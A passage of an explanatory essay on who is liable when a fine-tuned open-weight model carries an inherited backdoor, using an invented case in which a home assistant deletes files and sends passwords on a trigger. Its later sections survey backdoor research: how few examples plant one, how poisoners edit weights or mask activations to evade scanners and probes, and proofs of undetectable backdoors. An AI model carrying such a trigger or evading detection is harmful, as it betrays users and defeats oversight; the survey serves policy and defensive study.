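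The third premise is a prediction, and food donation provides some evidence for it. The US Congress passed a law to protect food donors in 1996, partly because Walmart had held back donations for fear of being sued. Yet a review ten years later found no documented lawsuit against a food donor, before or after the law. So fear of liability can discourage gifts even when the real risk is tiny.

### Why charity stopped being a defence

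Choi replies mainly that American courts already tried protecting generous people and organisations from lawsuits, then gave it up. In 1876 Massachusetts adopted charitable immunity, the rule that a victim cannot sue a charity for negligence. By 1938 about 40 states had it. Courts began to reject it in the 1940s, and most states have since abandoned it. Judges concluded that doing good in general does not excuse harming a particular person. They also noted that charities could by then buy liability insurance cheaply.

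Lawmakers later restored some protection for particular gifts, but never complete immunity. All fifty states passed laws to protect food donors. California's law, the first, still allowed claims for gross negligence (especially serious carelessness) and deliberate harm. The 1996 federal law makes the same two exceptions.

Donated blood is a closer comparison with a backdoored model, because it can carry an infection that no available test detects. Nearly every state bars strict liability for infected blood but allows negligence claims. Choi also cites evidence that too much protection from liability can slow safety improvements. In the late 1960s, researchers developed a cheap way to remove hepatitis B from blood plasma, but it was not commonly used until the early 1980s.

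Choi concludes that people who donate code should be liable if they are negligent, though perhaps only if they are grossly negligent or fall below professional standards. Choi would exempt code that researchers share for academic purposes. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) extends the argument to AI models and objects to making liability depend on how open a model is. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) likewise argues against giving generative AI special treatment just because it is open source.

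This history is a strong argument against complete immunity but a weak one for strict liability, which lawmakers deliberately ruled out for blood. It therefore challenges the EU's exclusion less than it first appears to. The Directive exempts non-commercial suppliers from strict liability and leaves negligence claims to national law, which is roughly the American approach to blood.

Arden is a business, so American law may treat its free release of the weights as a sale. Under section 406 of an older Restatement, a manufacturer that gives away a product in the course of its business is liable as if it had sold it. However, a comment elsewhere in the same Restatement limits strict liability to sellers. Arden could rely on that comment, but a victim would reply that the free weights help sell Arden's hosting.

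### The shield for implant materials

American law also protects some suppliers who sell at a profit. After patients sued Du Pont over its Teflon in jaw implants, other suppliers had good reason to avoid the implant business. In the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, the US Congress found that courts had very rarely held such suppliers liable, but that suppliers had stopped selling some materials to implant makers, partly because of the cost of lawsuits. Congress feared that this would lead to a shortage of life-saving devices.

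The Act shields a supplier from claims by patients unless one of three things is true:

- The supplier also made the implant.
- The supplier also sold the implant.
- The material did not match the contract or failed to meet its specifications, and this caused the harm.

The relevant specifications include any that the supplier published, gave to the buyer or filed with the regulator. A supplier can ask the court to dismiss a case before the patient's lawyers can demand most of the supplier's documents. The Act's findings state that its protections "do not protect negligent suppliers", and *Good News About Biomaterials, But* (1998), in the trade magazine MD+DI, also mentioned an exception for negligence.

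The Act would probably have shielded Du Pont, whose film was what the company said it was, but it would not shield a supplier that delivered contaminated film. Ordinary law would decide whether that supplier was liable. By this standard, a backdoor looks like contamination, so even a law written to protect suppliers gives Arden little support.

But Arden could argue that its model met every specification. A free model's closest equivalent to a specification is its model card, in which the developer describes the model's training, test results and intended uses. If the developer states in the card that the model protects users' private data, a model that sends passwords to a stranger does not match it. If the card contains only test scores, a backdoored model may match it perfectly. A shield for open weights that copied the Act would therefore reward developers for promising as little as possible.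 Lawmakers could avoid this by writing a minimum specification into the law, including a requirement that the model contain no planted behaviour.

To justify the shield, they would also need evidence that liability was stopping companies like Arden from publishing weights. Congress acted on a similar problem, because suppliers were already leaving the market.

### What a licence disclaimer can do

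Nearly all software licences state that the software comes "as is", with no promise of quality, and that its maker accepts no liability. Arden's licence probably does too. Such a clause would protect Arden most against Birch, which is a business and accepted the licence when it downloaded the weights.

Birch will have losses of its own, such as refunds, lost sales and the cost of retraining the assistant on another model. The Directive does not cover a company's losses, and American tort law would not help much either. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) explains that it generally does not require developers to compensate others for economic losses from bad code. Birch would have to rely on a contract, and under its only contract with Arden, Arden owes it nothing. That clause has limits, particularly if Arden planted the backdoor itself. German law, for example, does not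 let a party exclude liability in advance for its own deliberate wrongdoing.

The disclaimer may also affect recourse. Suppose Arden's release was commercial, making both companies liable, and Birch has paid the households. Under Article 12(2), Birch loses its right of recourse against Arden if it agreed to waive that right and Arden was a small enterprise when it released the software. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting any linked companies. The Directive does not expressly address waivers in favour of larger developers, so national law would probably decide whether they are valid. It is unclear whether a standard "as is" clause counts as a waiver, since it may not mention recourse.

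The disclaimer has no effect against the households, because Article 15 prevents any contract, including Arden's licence and Birch's terms of sale, from limiting what a company owes an injured person under the Directive. Birch's 20 business customers lack this protection because their €1,000,000 loss falls outside the Directive. If national law allows it, a clause in Birch's terms could leave them with much less compensation, or none.

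Disclaimers are also limited because they bind only the people who agree to them. A customer's daughter who kept her photographs on the family computer never accepted terms from Birch or Arden. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in a newsletter on AI policy, argues that contracts are the best way for an AI company and its customers to divide foreseeable risks, and warns that lawsuits could badly damage innovation. This is reasonable for Arden and Birch, who could negotiate a price for the risk. But one reader replied that the hard question is what a careless developer owes to an injured person who has no contract with it. The essay suggests that contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but the daughter would then depend on a bargain between two companies that had no particular reason to protect her.

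### The hosting site

Birch may have downloaded the weights from a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Under the Directive, a site that only passes on other people's products is at most a distributor. A distributor is liable only if the victim can't identify a liable company in the EU, asks the distributor to name one, and the distributor fails to do so within a month. If Birch is in the EU, its customers already have a company to sue, so they have no claim against the site.

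The site is more exposed to liability when somebody downloads a backdoored model directly and runs it at home. If Arden has no importer or representative in the EU, naming Arden may not be enough, because under the Directive the site must name a company in the EU or the distributor that supplied the site. If an anonymous user uploaded the model, the site may have nobody to name.

The site could reply that it is not a distributor, because under Recital 14 posting free software on an open repository does not count as supplying it on the market unless it is part of a commercial activity. The recital does not specify whose activity matters. A hobbyist who uploads a model isn't running a business, but the site may make money from its visitors. A separate rule covers online marketplaces, but only if an ordinary consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, was supplying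 the product. A download page with Arden's name on it would not give that impression.

The US law Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Hyperdimensional notes that it does not protect software in general. A hosting site would argue that uploaded weights are another kind of user content, while a victim would say a working model is more like a product.

Choi would make these sites liable for their own negligence, much as blood banks are. Their duties could include checking who uploads code, scanning it for known weaknesses and warning users about abandoned projects. Scanning would do little against a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows, but identity checks could help victims find the poisoner. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, now requires a two-step login, which makes accounts harder to steal but does not reveal who owns them. Identity checks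 would also take away some contributors' privacy. Courts have faced the same problem in cases about infected blood, where some refused to reveal donors' names for fear of discouraging donations, though courts have more recently been readier to order disclosure.

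## When fine-tuning makes the fine-tuner the manufacturer

Birch changed Arden's model before selling it, so Arden will argue that any fault is Birch's. EU law has two tests for when altering a product shifts responsibility. The test in the AI Act determines who owes duties, such as keeping technical documents, to regulators and other firms. The test in the Product Liability Directive determines who compensates victims. Both deal mainly with dangers that the alteration adds, so they are awkward to apply to a backdoor that was already there.

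### One third of the original training

The AI Act puts most duties concerning a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on its "provider", the firm that develops the model and places it on the EU market. The Act does not specify when a firm that alters such a model becomes a provider too. The European Commission (2025) took the view in its July guidelines that this happens only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission uses compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, as an indicator. A fine-tuner is likely to become a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

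Suppose Arden's model has 8 billion parameters and Arden trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If Birch fine-tunes all the weights on 50 million tokens, it uses 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. It would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If Arden has not published its figure and Birch cannot estimate it, the threshold for this kind of model becomes a third of 10²³ operations, and Birch is still about 14,000 times below it. For the most powerful models, the substitute threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

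Some firms do train this much. Anysphere may have used about three times its base model's compute on Composer 2, which is nine times the threshold. Reinforcement learning can also take a lot of compute. Hacker and Holweg mention in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the later stages of training may have taken 40% of the compute for OpenAI's o1, which is two thirds of what the earlier stages used.

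The threshold is a poor way to identify backdoored models. The Commission chose it because that much training is expected to change a model noticeably, but planting a backdoor takes very little training. Zhan and colleagues used 2,345 pairs of examples. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, that comes to about 47 million tokens, slightly fewer than in Birch's honest fine-tuning. A poisoner could therefore add a backdoor to Arden's model and republish it while staying far below the threshold.

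A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold would normally have duties only for its own modification, not for everything in the base model. It would document what it changed, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. However, if the Act classes the base model as posing systemic risk, the fine-tuner must assess and reduce the systemic risks of the modified model, which could include risks inherited from the base model.

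*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, an article by the law firm Orrick (2025), points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines identify who must update a model's documentation after an alteration below the threshold. This implies that the original provider must do so, even if it knows nothing about the change, unless the fine-tuner releases the model under its own name. Orrick suggests contracts that oblige fine-tuners to report their changes and allow audits. Such contracts are hard to combine with an open-source licence, which must let anyone modify the model freely. Arden may not have to document the base model for Birch, since optional paid hosting does not remove the Act's exemption for some openly licensed models.

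It is also unclear whether several small modifications add up. Birch would have to repeat its training 100,000 times for this to matter.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not legally binding and apply only to the AI Act. A judge deciding who should compensate Birch's customers therefore does not have to use the one-third figure.

### High-risk systems and their new dates

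The AI Act has a different rule for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and this rule does not depend on the amount of compute. A firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one that is already on the market, or if it gives another system a high-risk purpose. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment (the formal check before sale) and it either affects compliance with the Act's safety requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

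Birch's home assistant is probably not high-risk. If Birch adapted it to help employers choose between applicants, Birch would become the provider of a high-risk system, however little training it had done. The boundary is disputed. Hacker and Holweg think that a company becomes a provider as soon as its personnel department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers it less clear that a company becomes a provider when its staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

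In one of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of a recruitment tool replaces its general-purpose model with a newer version. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor's original assessment anticipated such updates. Because a vendor can define the scope of that assessment broadly, it could introduce a backdoored model through a routine update without having to reassess the tool.

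The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk systems built into other products. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

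The new liability Directive therefore starts to apply almost a year before the first of these high-risk duties. If Birch launched a recruitment version of its assistant in January 2027, victims could claim compensation under the Directive even though the AI Act's high-risk requirements did not yet apply.

### Altering a product or building a new one

Under Article 8(2) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer. But under Article 11(1)(g), the modifier has a defence if it proves that the defect relates to "a part of the product not affected by the modification". The recitals justify this defence as fair to firms that refurbish and upgrade goods. A firm that fits new batteries to old laptops, for example, should pay if a battery catches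 fire, but not if a power socket it never touched gives someone a shock.

Whether Birch can use this defence depends on what it supplies:

| What Birch supplies | Birch's likely status | Defence for an unaffected part |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant with the fine-tuned model inside | Manufacturer of the assistant | No |
| Substantially modified weights under Arden's name | Modifier, treated as a manufacturer | Yes |
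| Slightly modified weights under Arden's name | Distributor | Rarely needed |
| Modified weights under Birch's own name | Manufacturer, because of the name | Doubtful |

In the invented case, Birch sells an assistant, so it is the manufacturer of a new product and is liable for every component it put inside. To avoid liability for the households' €600,000, Birch could argue that it is also a modifier, since it altered Arden's model before building it in. A court should probably reject this argument. The modifier's defence exists to limit the extra liability that Article 8(2) creates, and if it also covered product makers, they could escape liability for a bad component by first altering some other part of it.

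The Directive treats a firm as the manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name, trademark or other distinguishing feature on a product. Hacker and Holweg would apply a similar rule to general-purpose models under the AI Act. They think a firm could avoid that rule by giving the model an invented name, such as "UnicornGPT", instead of its own. This may not work under the Directive, because an invented name can still be a trademark.

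It seems odd that Birch's defence can depend on how it packages the same weights. The best justification is that the buyer of a finished assistant deals with Birch and may never have heard of Arden. Birch also decides what the assistant may do on the customer's computer, a decision that someone who only publishes weights doesn't make.

### Which modifications are substantial

Under Article 4(18), a modification is substantial if product safety law treats it as substantial. If that law sets no threshold, a substantial modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk.

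Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is the relevant safety law, so any firm that becomes a new provider under the Act should also be a new manufacturer under the Directive. This would spare firms from applying two definitions. However, the Act defines substantial modification only for high-risk systems, and they extend the definition to general-purpose models by analogy. A court might not accept their argument, in which case the two conditions would apply.

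Suppose Birch publishes its fine-tuned weights instead of selling an assistant. Arden released its model for others to adapt, so a competent risk assessment would have foreseen that somebody might train it to tidy files. If Arden's assessment did foresee this, Birch's modification is not substantial, even if it is dangerous. Birch's training also made the backdoor less likely to activate, but teaching the model to delete files may have created a new risk.

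The article requires both conditions. A victim could point to Recital 39, under which it is enough that a modification changes the product's intended functions, its compliance with safety requirements or its risk profile, but a recital cannot override an article.

### What counts as an unaffected part

If Birch counts as a modifier, it has to prove that its training did not affect the part containing the defect. The Directive does not define "part", a term that is easy to apply to a laptop but hard to apply to a model.

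Birch's case is strongest if it trained an adapter, because Arden's weights are then unchanged, which a checksum can prove. Birch can also switch the adapter off, insert the trigger and show that the base model alone deletes files. A victim would reply that the model calculates with the sum of the base weights and the adapter, so the adapter affects everything the model does, including its response to the trigger.

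Engineers also often merge an adapter into the base weights and save the result as one file. This changes the stored numbers but leaves the model's behaviour the same, apart from small rounding errors. If the defence depended on which numbers had changed, Birch could lose it by saving the same model in a different format.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight slightly, so if "part" means a set of weights, no part is unaffected. Birch would have to argue that the backdoor is the part, and show that the trigger works equally well before and after fine-tuning. This argument makes technical sense, because the model's behaviour causes the harm, rather than any particular weight. However, it stretches the ordinary meaning of "part", and European courts tend to read defences to product liability narrowly.

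The hardest case is Birch's, where training has weakened the backdoor without removing it. If the trigger worked every time in Arden's model and works one time in five in Birch's, Birch has clearly affected the backdoor, so on a literal reading it has no defence. Yet if 2,100 customers each met the trigger once, the unmodified model would have harmed all of them instead of 420. On this reading, Birch would be better off if its training had not affected the backdoor.

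A court could avoid this by asking whether the modification made the damage more likely. All 420 victims would have suffered the same loss with the unmodified model, so Birch would keep its defence. It would lose the defence if its training had strengthened the backdoor, as supervised training did in Hu and colleagues' experiments. This reading fits the recital's aim of dividing risk fairly, although it requires more than the article's wording does. Birch would also need to know the trigger to measure the rate before or after its training.

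### Whether an open licence counts as consent

A modifier becomes a manufacturer under Article 8(2) only if it acts outside the original manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it "authorises or consents to" a modification by someone else, even a substantial one. Arden's licence allows anyone to modify the model, which seems to be authorisation in the ordinary sense.

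If a court agreed, Arden could not use the defence that a defect arose after release, because Article 11(2) removes that defence for a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Arden could then be liable for defects that strangers had added. A firm that published modified weights under Arden's name would not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), because it had acted with Arden's permission.

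This reading is doubtful. A developer that publishes weights under an open licence does not know who will modify them or how, and has no chance to refuse. If general permission were enough, Article 8(2) would hardly ever apply to open-source software. This reading would also favour a developer that banned modification but did nothing to enforce the ban.

Recital 18 gives Arden some support. Under it, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of another firm's component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. But the recital is about adding components, not modifying a product, and a licence that expressly permits modification does more than fail to prohibit it. The recital's example of consent is a smart home appliance maker that agrees to let another company supply updates for its appliance. That specific arrangement is much closer to the authorised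 commercial partnership that Moonshot described with Cursor than to a public download.

Arden would have more control if Birch had fine-tuned the model on Arden's servers. The Commission's guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important in deciding who has modified a model. A developer that keeps the weights can inspect the result, refuse a customer or replace the model. The ability to supply updates is also a form of control under Article 4(5) of the Directive. A victim might argue that Arden has this ability even for downloaded weights, since it can publish a corrected version, but Arden cannot install that version in Birch's product.

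For an ordinary inherited backdoor, Arden gains little by proving that it had no control, because the defect was already present when it released the model. Control becomes decisive if the backdoor was dormant until Birch's training activated it. Even if a court accepted that the defect arose only then, the victims could answer that Arden had authorised the training.

### Four proposals for fine-tuners

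Several authors have proposed clearer rules for fine-tuners. Most of them worry about someone making a safe model dangerous, so their proposals have to be tested on the opposite case, in which someone innocently fine-tunes a model that is already dangerous.

#### Comparing the model before and after

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured check of what could go wrong because of the modification. A fine-tuner would normally become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan revealed a major new risk. Training on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the scan, while training on hate speech would not. Birch's examples of tidy folders and completed forms look harmless and give no reason to suspect the backdoor, so Birch would probably pass.

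One proposal for assigning liability is to run the same tests on the original and modified models. If the original produces the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, its developer would be responsible. If only the modified model does, the fine-tuner would be responsible. If both contributed, a victim could claim the whole loss from either. The proposal includes a voluntary repository of unmodified models so that this comparison is possible. A new law could then presume that a developer who had not deposited a copy was at fault, or that its model was defective, unless the developer showed otherwise.

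For an ordinary inherited backdoor, the comparison gives a sensible answer only if somebody knows the trigger, because without it both models would look clean. Arden's model deletes files on command before Birch has touched it, so the loss should end up with Arden. The households could still claim from Birch, but Birch would have strong grounds for recourse against Arden. For a dormant backdoor, the test could point to the wrong firm, because the poisoner designed the backdoor so that the original model would pass and the modified one would fail.

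#### Liability based on control

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law is wrong to treat fine-tuning as ordinary use of a model, because fine-tuning changes what the model does and how risky it is. Zhang would base responsibility on how much control each party can exercise. A fine-tuner would owe a duty of care throughout the process, be responsible for its training data and for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable, and have to disclose risks and keep records.

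Birch had no control over the training that planted the backdoor, so this approach seems to place responsibility on Arden. Birch could still have breached the duty of care if a careful fine-tuner would have checked the base model first. Zhang's record-keeping duty would help when a backdoor is inherited, even if Birch had done nothing wrong, because Birch's records could show which version of the model it started from and what its own training data did and did not contain.

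#### Regulating the base developer first

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three policies: regulating fine-tuners directly, making base developers reduce the risks of later modification, and relying on existing tort law and voluntary guidance. It recommends guidance for everyone and duties for base developers, with targeted duties for fine-tuners only where they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Fine-tuners are numerous and varied, and may know too little about the underlying model to find its dangers.

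That last point applies even more strongly to a backdoor, because its maker has hidden it on purpose. But the duties that Williams and colleagues suggest do not quite fit this case. They want a base developer to limit harmful modifications, whereas Birch needs Arden to deliver a clean model. They also suggest that some fine-tuners should test for new dangerous capabilities, but a test only for changes could miss a backdoor already in the base model. Their reasons for regulating the base developer still support a duty on Arden to protect its training data, because one firm can do this once for everyone who downloads the model.

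#### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a draft law for American states, published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The bill would make the developer of a frontier model its manufacturer unless the developer proved that somebody else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration had caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration, and neither would any modification that the developer should have known releasing the model would enable.

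This gives the clearest answer for an inherited backdoor. Birch's training is routine and did not create the backdoor, so Arden remains the manufacturer. Birch could still be liable to the victims alongside Arden, as a distributor or deployer, but only to the extent that its own acts or omissions were a legal cause of the harm. A court dividing the loss would consider how much each firm contributed to the defect and how much it could have known, and both factors favour Birch. Arden could not use a contract to make Birch cover Arden's liability under the bill. Releasing the model before the bill took effect would not protect Arden either, because the bill would apply to any harm that occurred after that date.

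The bill might not cover Arden. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations in training, a threshold the draft leaves open to change, or that develop a model that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure if it ran without meaningful human control. Arden's 7.2 × 10²³ operations are less than a hundredth of that threshold, and a model that fills in forms may not be dangerous enough to meet the second condition.

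The bill may instead put too much liability on larger developers of open-weight models. Anyone who publishes weights should know that somebody could train a backdoor into them, so a developer might be unable to blame even a malicious fine-tuner for altering the model. The developer could still argue that its own model was not defective and that its release was not a legal cause of the harm. But if a stranger had planted the backdoor after release, the developer would be defending itself against liability for a danger it could not have removed.

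## Defects that testing could not have found

Under strict liability it hardly matters how careful Birch was, but EU law excuses a company that proves nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge then available. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. Whether it covers a hidden backdoor depends partly on how well researchers can detect backdoors, and partly on whether a company can plead ignorance of a particular backdoor when everyone in its industry knows that models may contain them.

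### Searching for the trigger

A tester looking for a backdoor's trigger can't try every possible input. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which gives over 3 × 10²² possible strings of five tokens.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that narrows the search. It relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training examples, and that backdoored models memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

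1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. A backdoored model often recites its poisoned examples.
2. It picks out the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It scores each string for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes unusually predictable, and that output differs from what the model would otherwise have written.
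4. It tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a fixed phrase, and the scanner caught 36. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample that small.

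If one base model in 100 had a fixed-phrase backdoor, a clean scan at these rates would reduce the chance that Arden's model had one to about one in 800. But Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Arden's backdoor deletes files and sends passwords, so the exact commands probably vary with the user's folders. For the last step, Birch would also need to design a check that recognises destructive commands.

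Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which makes them somewhat easier for the scanner to find. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. However, they acknowledge that a poisoner could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

A poisoner could also edit a model's weights directly, which leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) ran a smaller test, inspired by the scanner, on two backdoored versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. The version trained on poisoned examples produced the malicious phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, but never the trigger. The version with directly edited weights produced neither.

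#### Trying candidates one by one

A simpler method is to try a long list of possible triggers. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the tester knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens, and the real trigger, into roughly 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

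These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, whereas Birch would have to guess it. The method also produces false leads. One model misbehaved in response to 97% of the random tokens, so it meant nothing that the real trigger ranked first. Three more sophisticated searches adjusted a string step by step to provoke the behaviour, but they never found the trigger. Instead they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training even if it has no backdoor.

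*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find a backdoor's trigger without running the model. In two small models, a statistic calculated from the weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the entire vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors. This is an exception to the general rule that nobody can read a backdoor in the weights. The statistic was less reliable when the poisoner had prepared for it. In eight such models, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network but not overall.

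### Reading internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces numbers called activations. A tester can train a probe, a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, on deliberately backdoored models, such probes had a more than 99% chance of giving a higher warning score to a randomly chosen bad case than to a randomly chosen good one. Some of these probes worked without having been trained on the trigger.

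However, a probe warns only when the trigger is present, so Birch would learn little from it before release. It would be more useful inside the finished assistant, where it could block an action as soon as it gave a warning. The results in *Malice in Agentland* are a reason for caution about such safeguards. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs or actions, and one detector that examines weights. None of them reliably caught or prevented the data leaks.

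Other researchers have studied harmless backdoors that make a model switch from English to another language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used the activations of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to separate prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in one 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger's signal stayed separate from the activity the model normally uses to represent language, so a defender checking that activity for early signs of French would have missed the signal.

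Testing without knowledge of the trigger may produce only a hint of a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detection method tested on a 7-billion-parameter model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor with that result would have good reason to investigate further but no proof that anything was wrong.

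Poisoners can also try to make the activations look normal. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to keep their activations on clean inputs close to those of the original model. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-parameter model, which the extra training ruined. Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time. The disguise therefore has drawbacks for the poisoner, at least with current techniques.

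### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

A tester with a clean copy of the same model can subtract one set of weights from the other and look for unusual changes. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a model with 2.78 billion parameters, in under six minutes by changing about 0.0002% of them. On eight test prompts, the altered model always predicted the same next token as the original. But the changes were obvious in the weights, where one row differed from the original by 226 standard deviations more than a typical row.

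A large difference shows that somebody changed the model, but not why. When Tanveer fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model once on poisoned data and once on harmless data, the largest differences were almost the same, at 14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations. The comparison is also useless to Birch if the backdoor was already in Arden's first release. If somebody tampered with the model later, a checksum would reveal it more easily.

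Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a clean copy, and ran it on 22 models. It classified four of the five backdoored models as backdoored, and the fifth, along with all 17 clean models, as only suspicious. Tanveer had refined the rules on these same models, so the results don't show how well the scanner would do on new ones. Its main practical weakness is that it cleared none of the models, so a firm choosing between base models would learn little from it.

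| Method | What the tester needs | Whether Birch has it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights, and a way to recognise the bad behaviour | Yes, with some work |
| Trying a list of triggers | A list that includes the trigger | Only by luck |
| Probe on internal activity | Access to the activations when the trigger appears | Only once the assistant is in use |
| Comparing weights | A clean copy of the model | Not if Arden's first release was poisoned |

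### What the undetectability theorem proves

These results leave open whether better tools will eventually find every backdoor, but cryptographers have proved that for some models they will not. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

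They proved two main results, which differ in what the bank can inspect.

In the first, the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The dishonest firm adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of the key can produce. The classifier behaves normally unless the application contains a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no practical amount of testing will find an application on which the backdoored classifier and the honest one differ. This method works for any classifier, but someone who could examine the classifier's internals might notice the added check.

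In the second result, the bank sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The firm follows the agreed training method, except that it replaces the random numbers the method starts from with numbers containing a pattern only the firm knows. Telling these from truly random numbers would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights.

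The second result does not apply to a model like Arden's. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains, the proof requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody has an exact formula for the distribution of weights after ordinary training. A language model also has many layers and takes text as input, and a poisoner cannot make the tiny numerical changes to text that the classifier backdoor uses.

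*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to language models, but under much stronger assumptions. The developer must first scramble the model with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works without changing what it does. The language-model version also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and the obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use. Arden published ordinary weights, so this theorem does not apply to them either.

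Later work goes further for other networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however much computing power it has. The attacker again uses them by slightly altering an input. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern trained networks that resisted the detectors tried in the paper, but acknowledges that it lacks a full proof of undetectability against a tester who can see the weights. For now, then, Birch could not cite a theorem to show that Arden's backdoor was undiscoverable, and would have to rely on the failure of the available tests.

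### The development-risk defence

Under Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a company avoids liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Recital 52 defines this as the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew.

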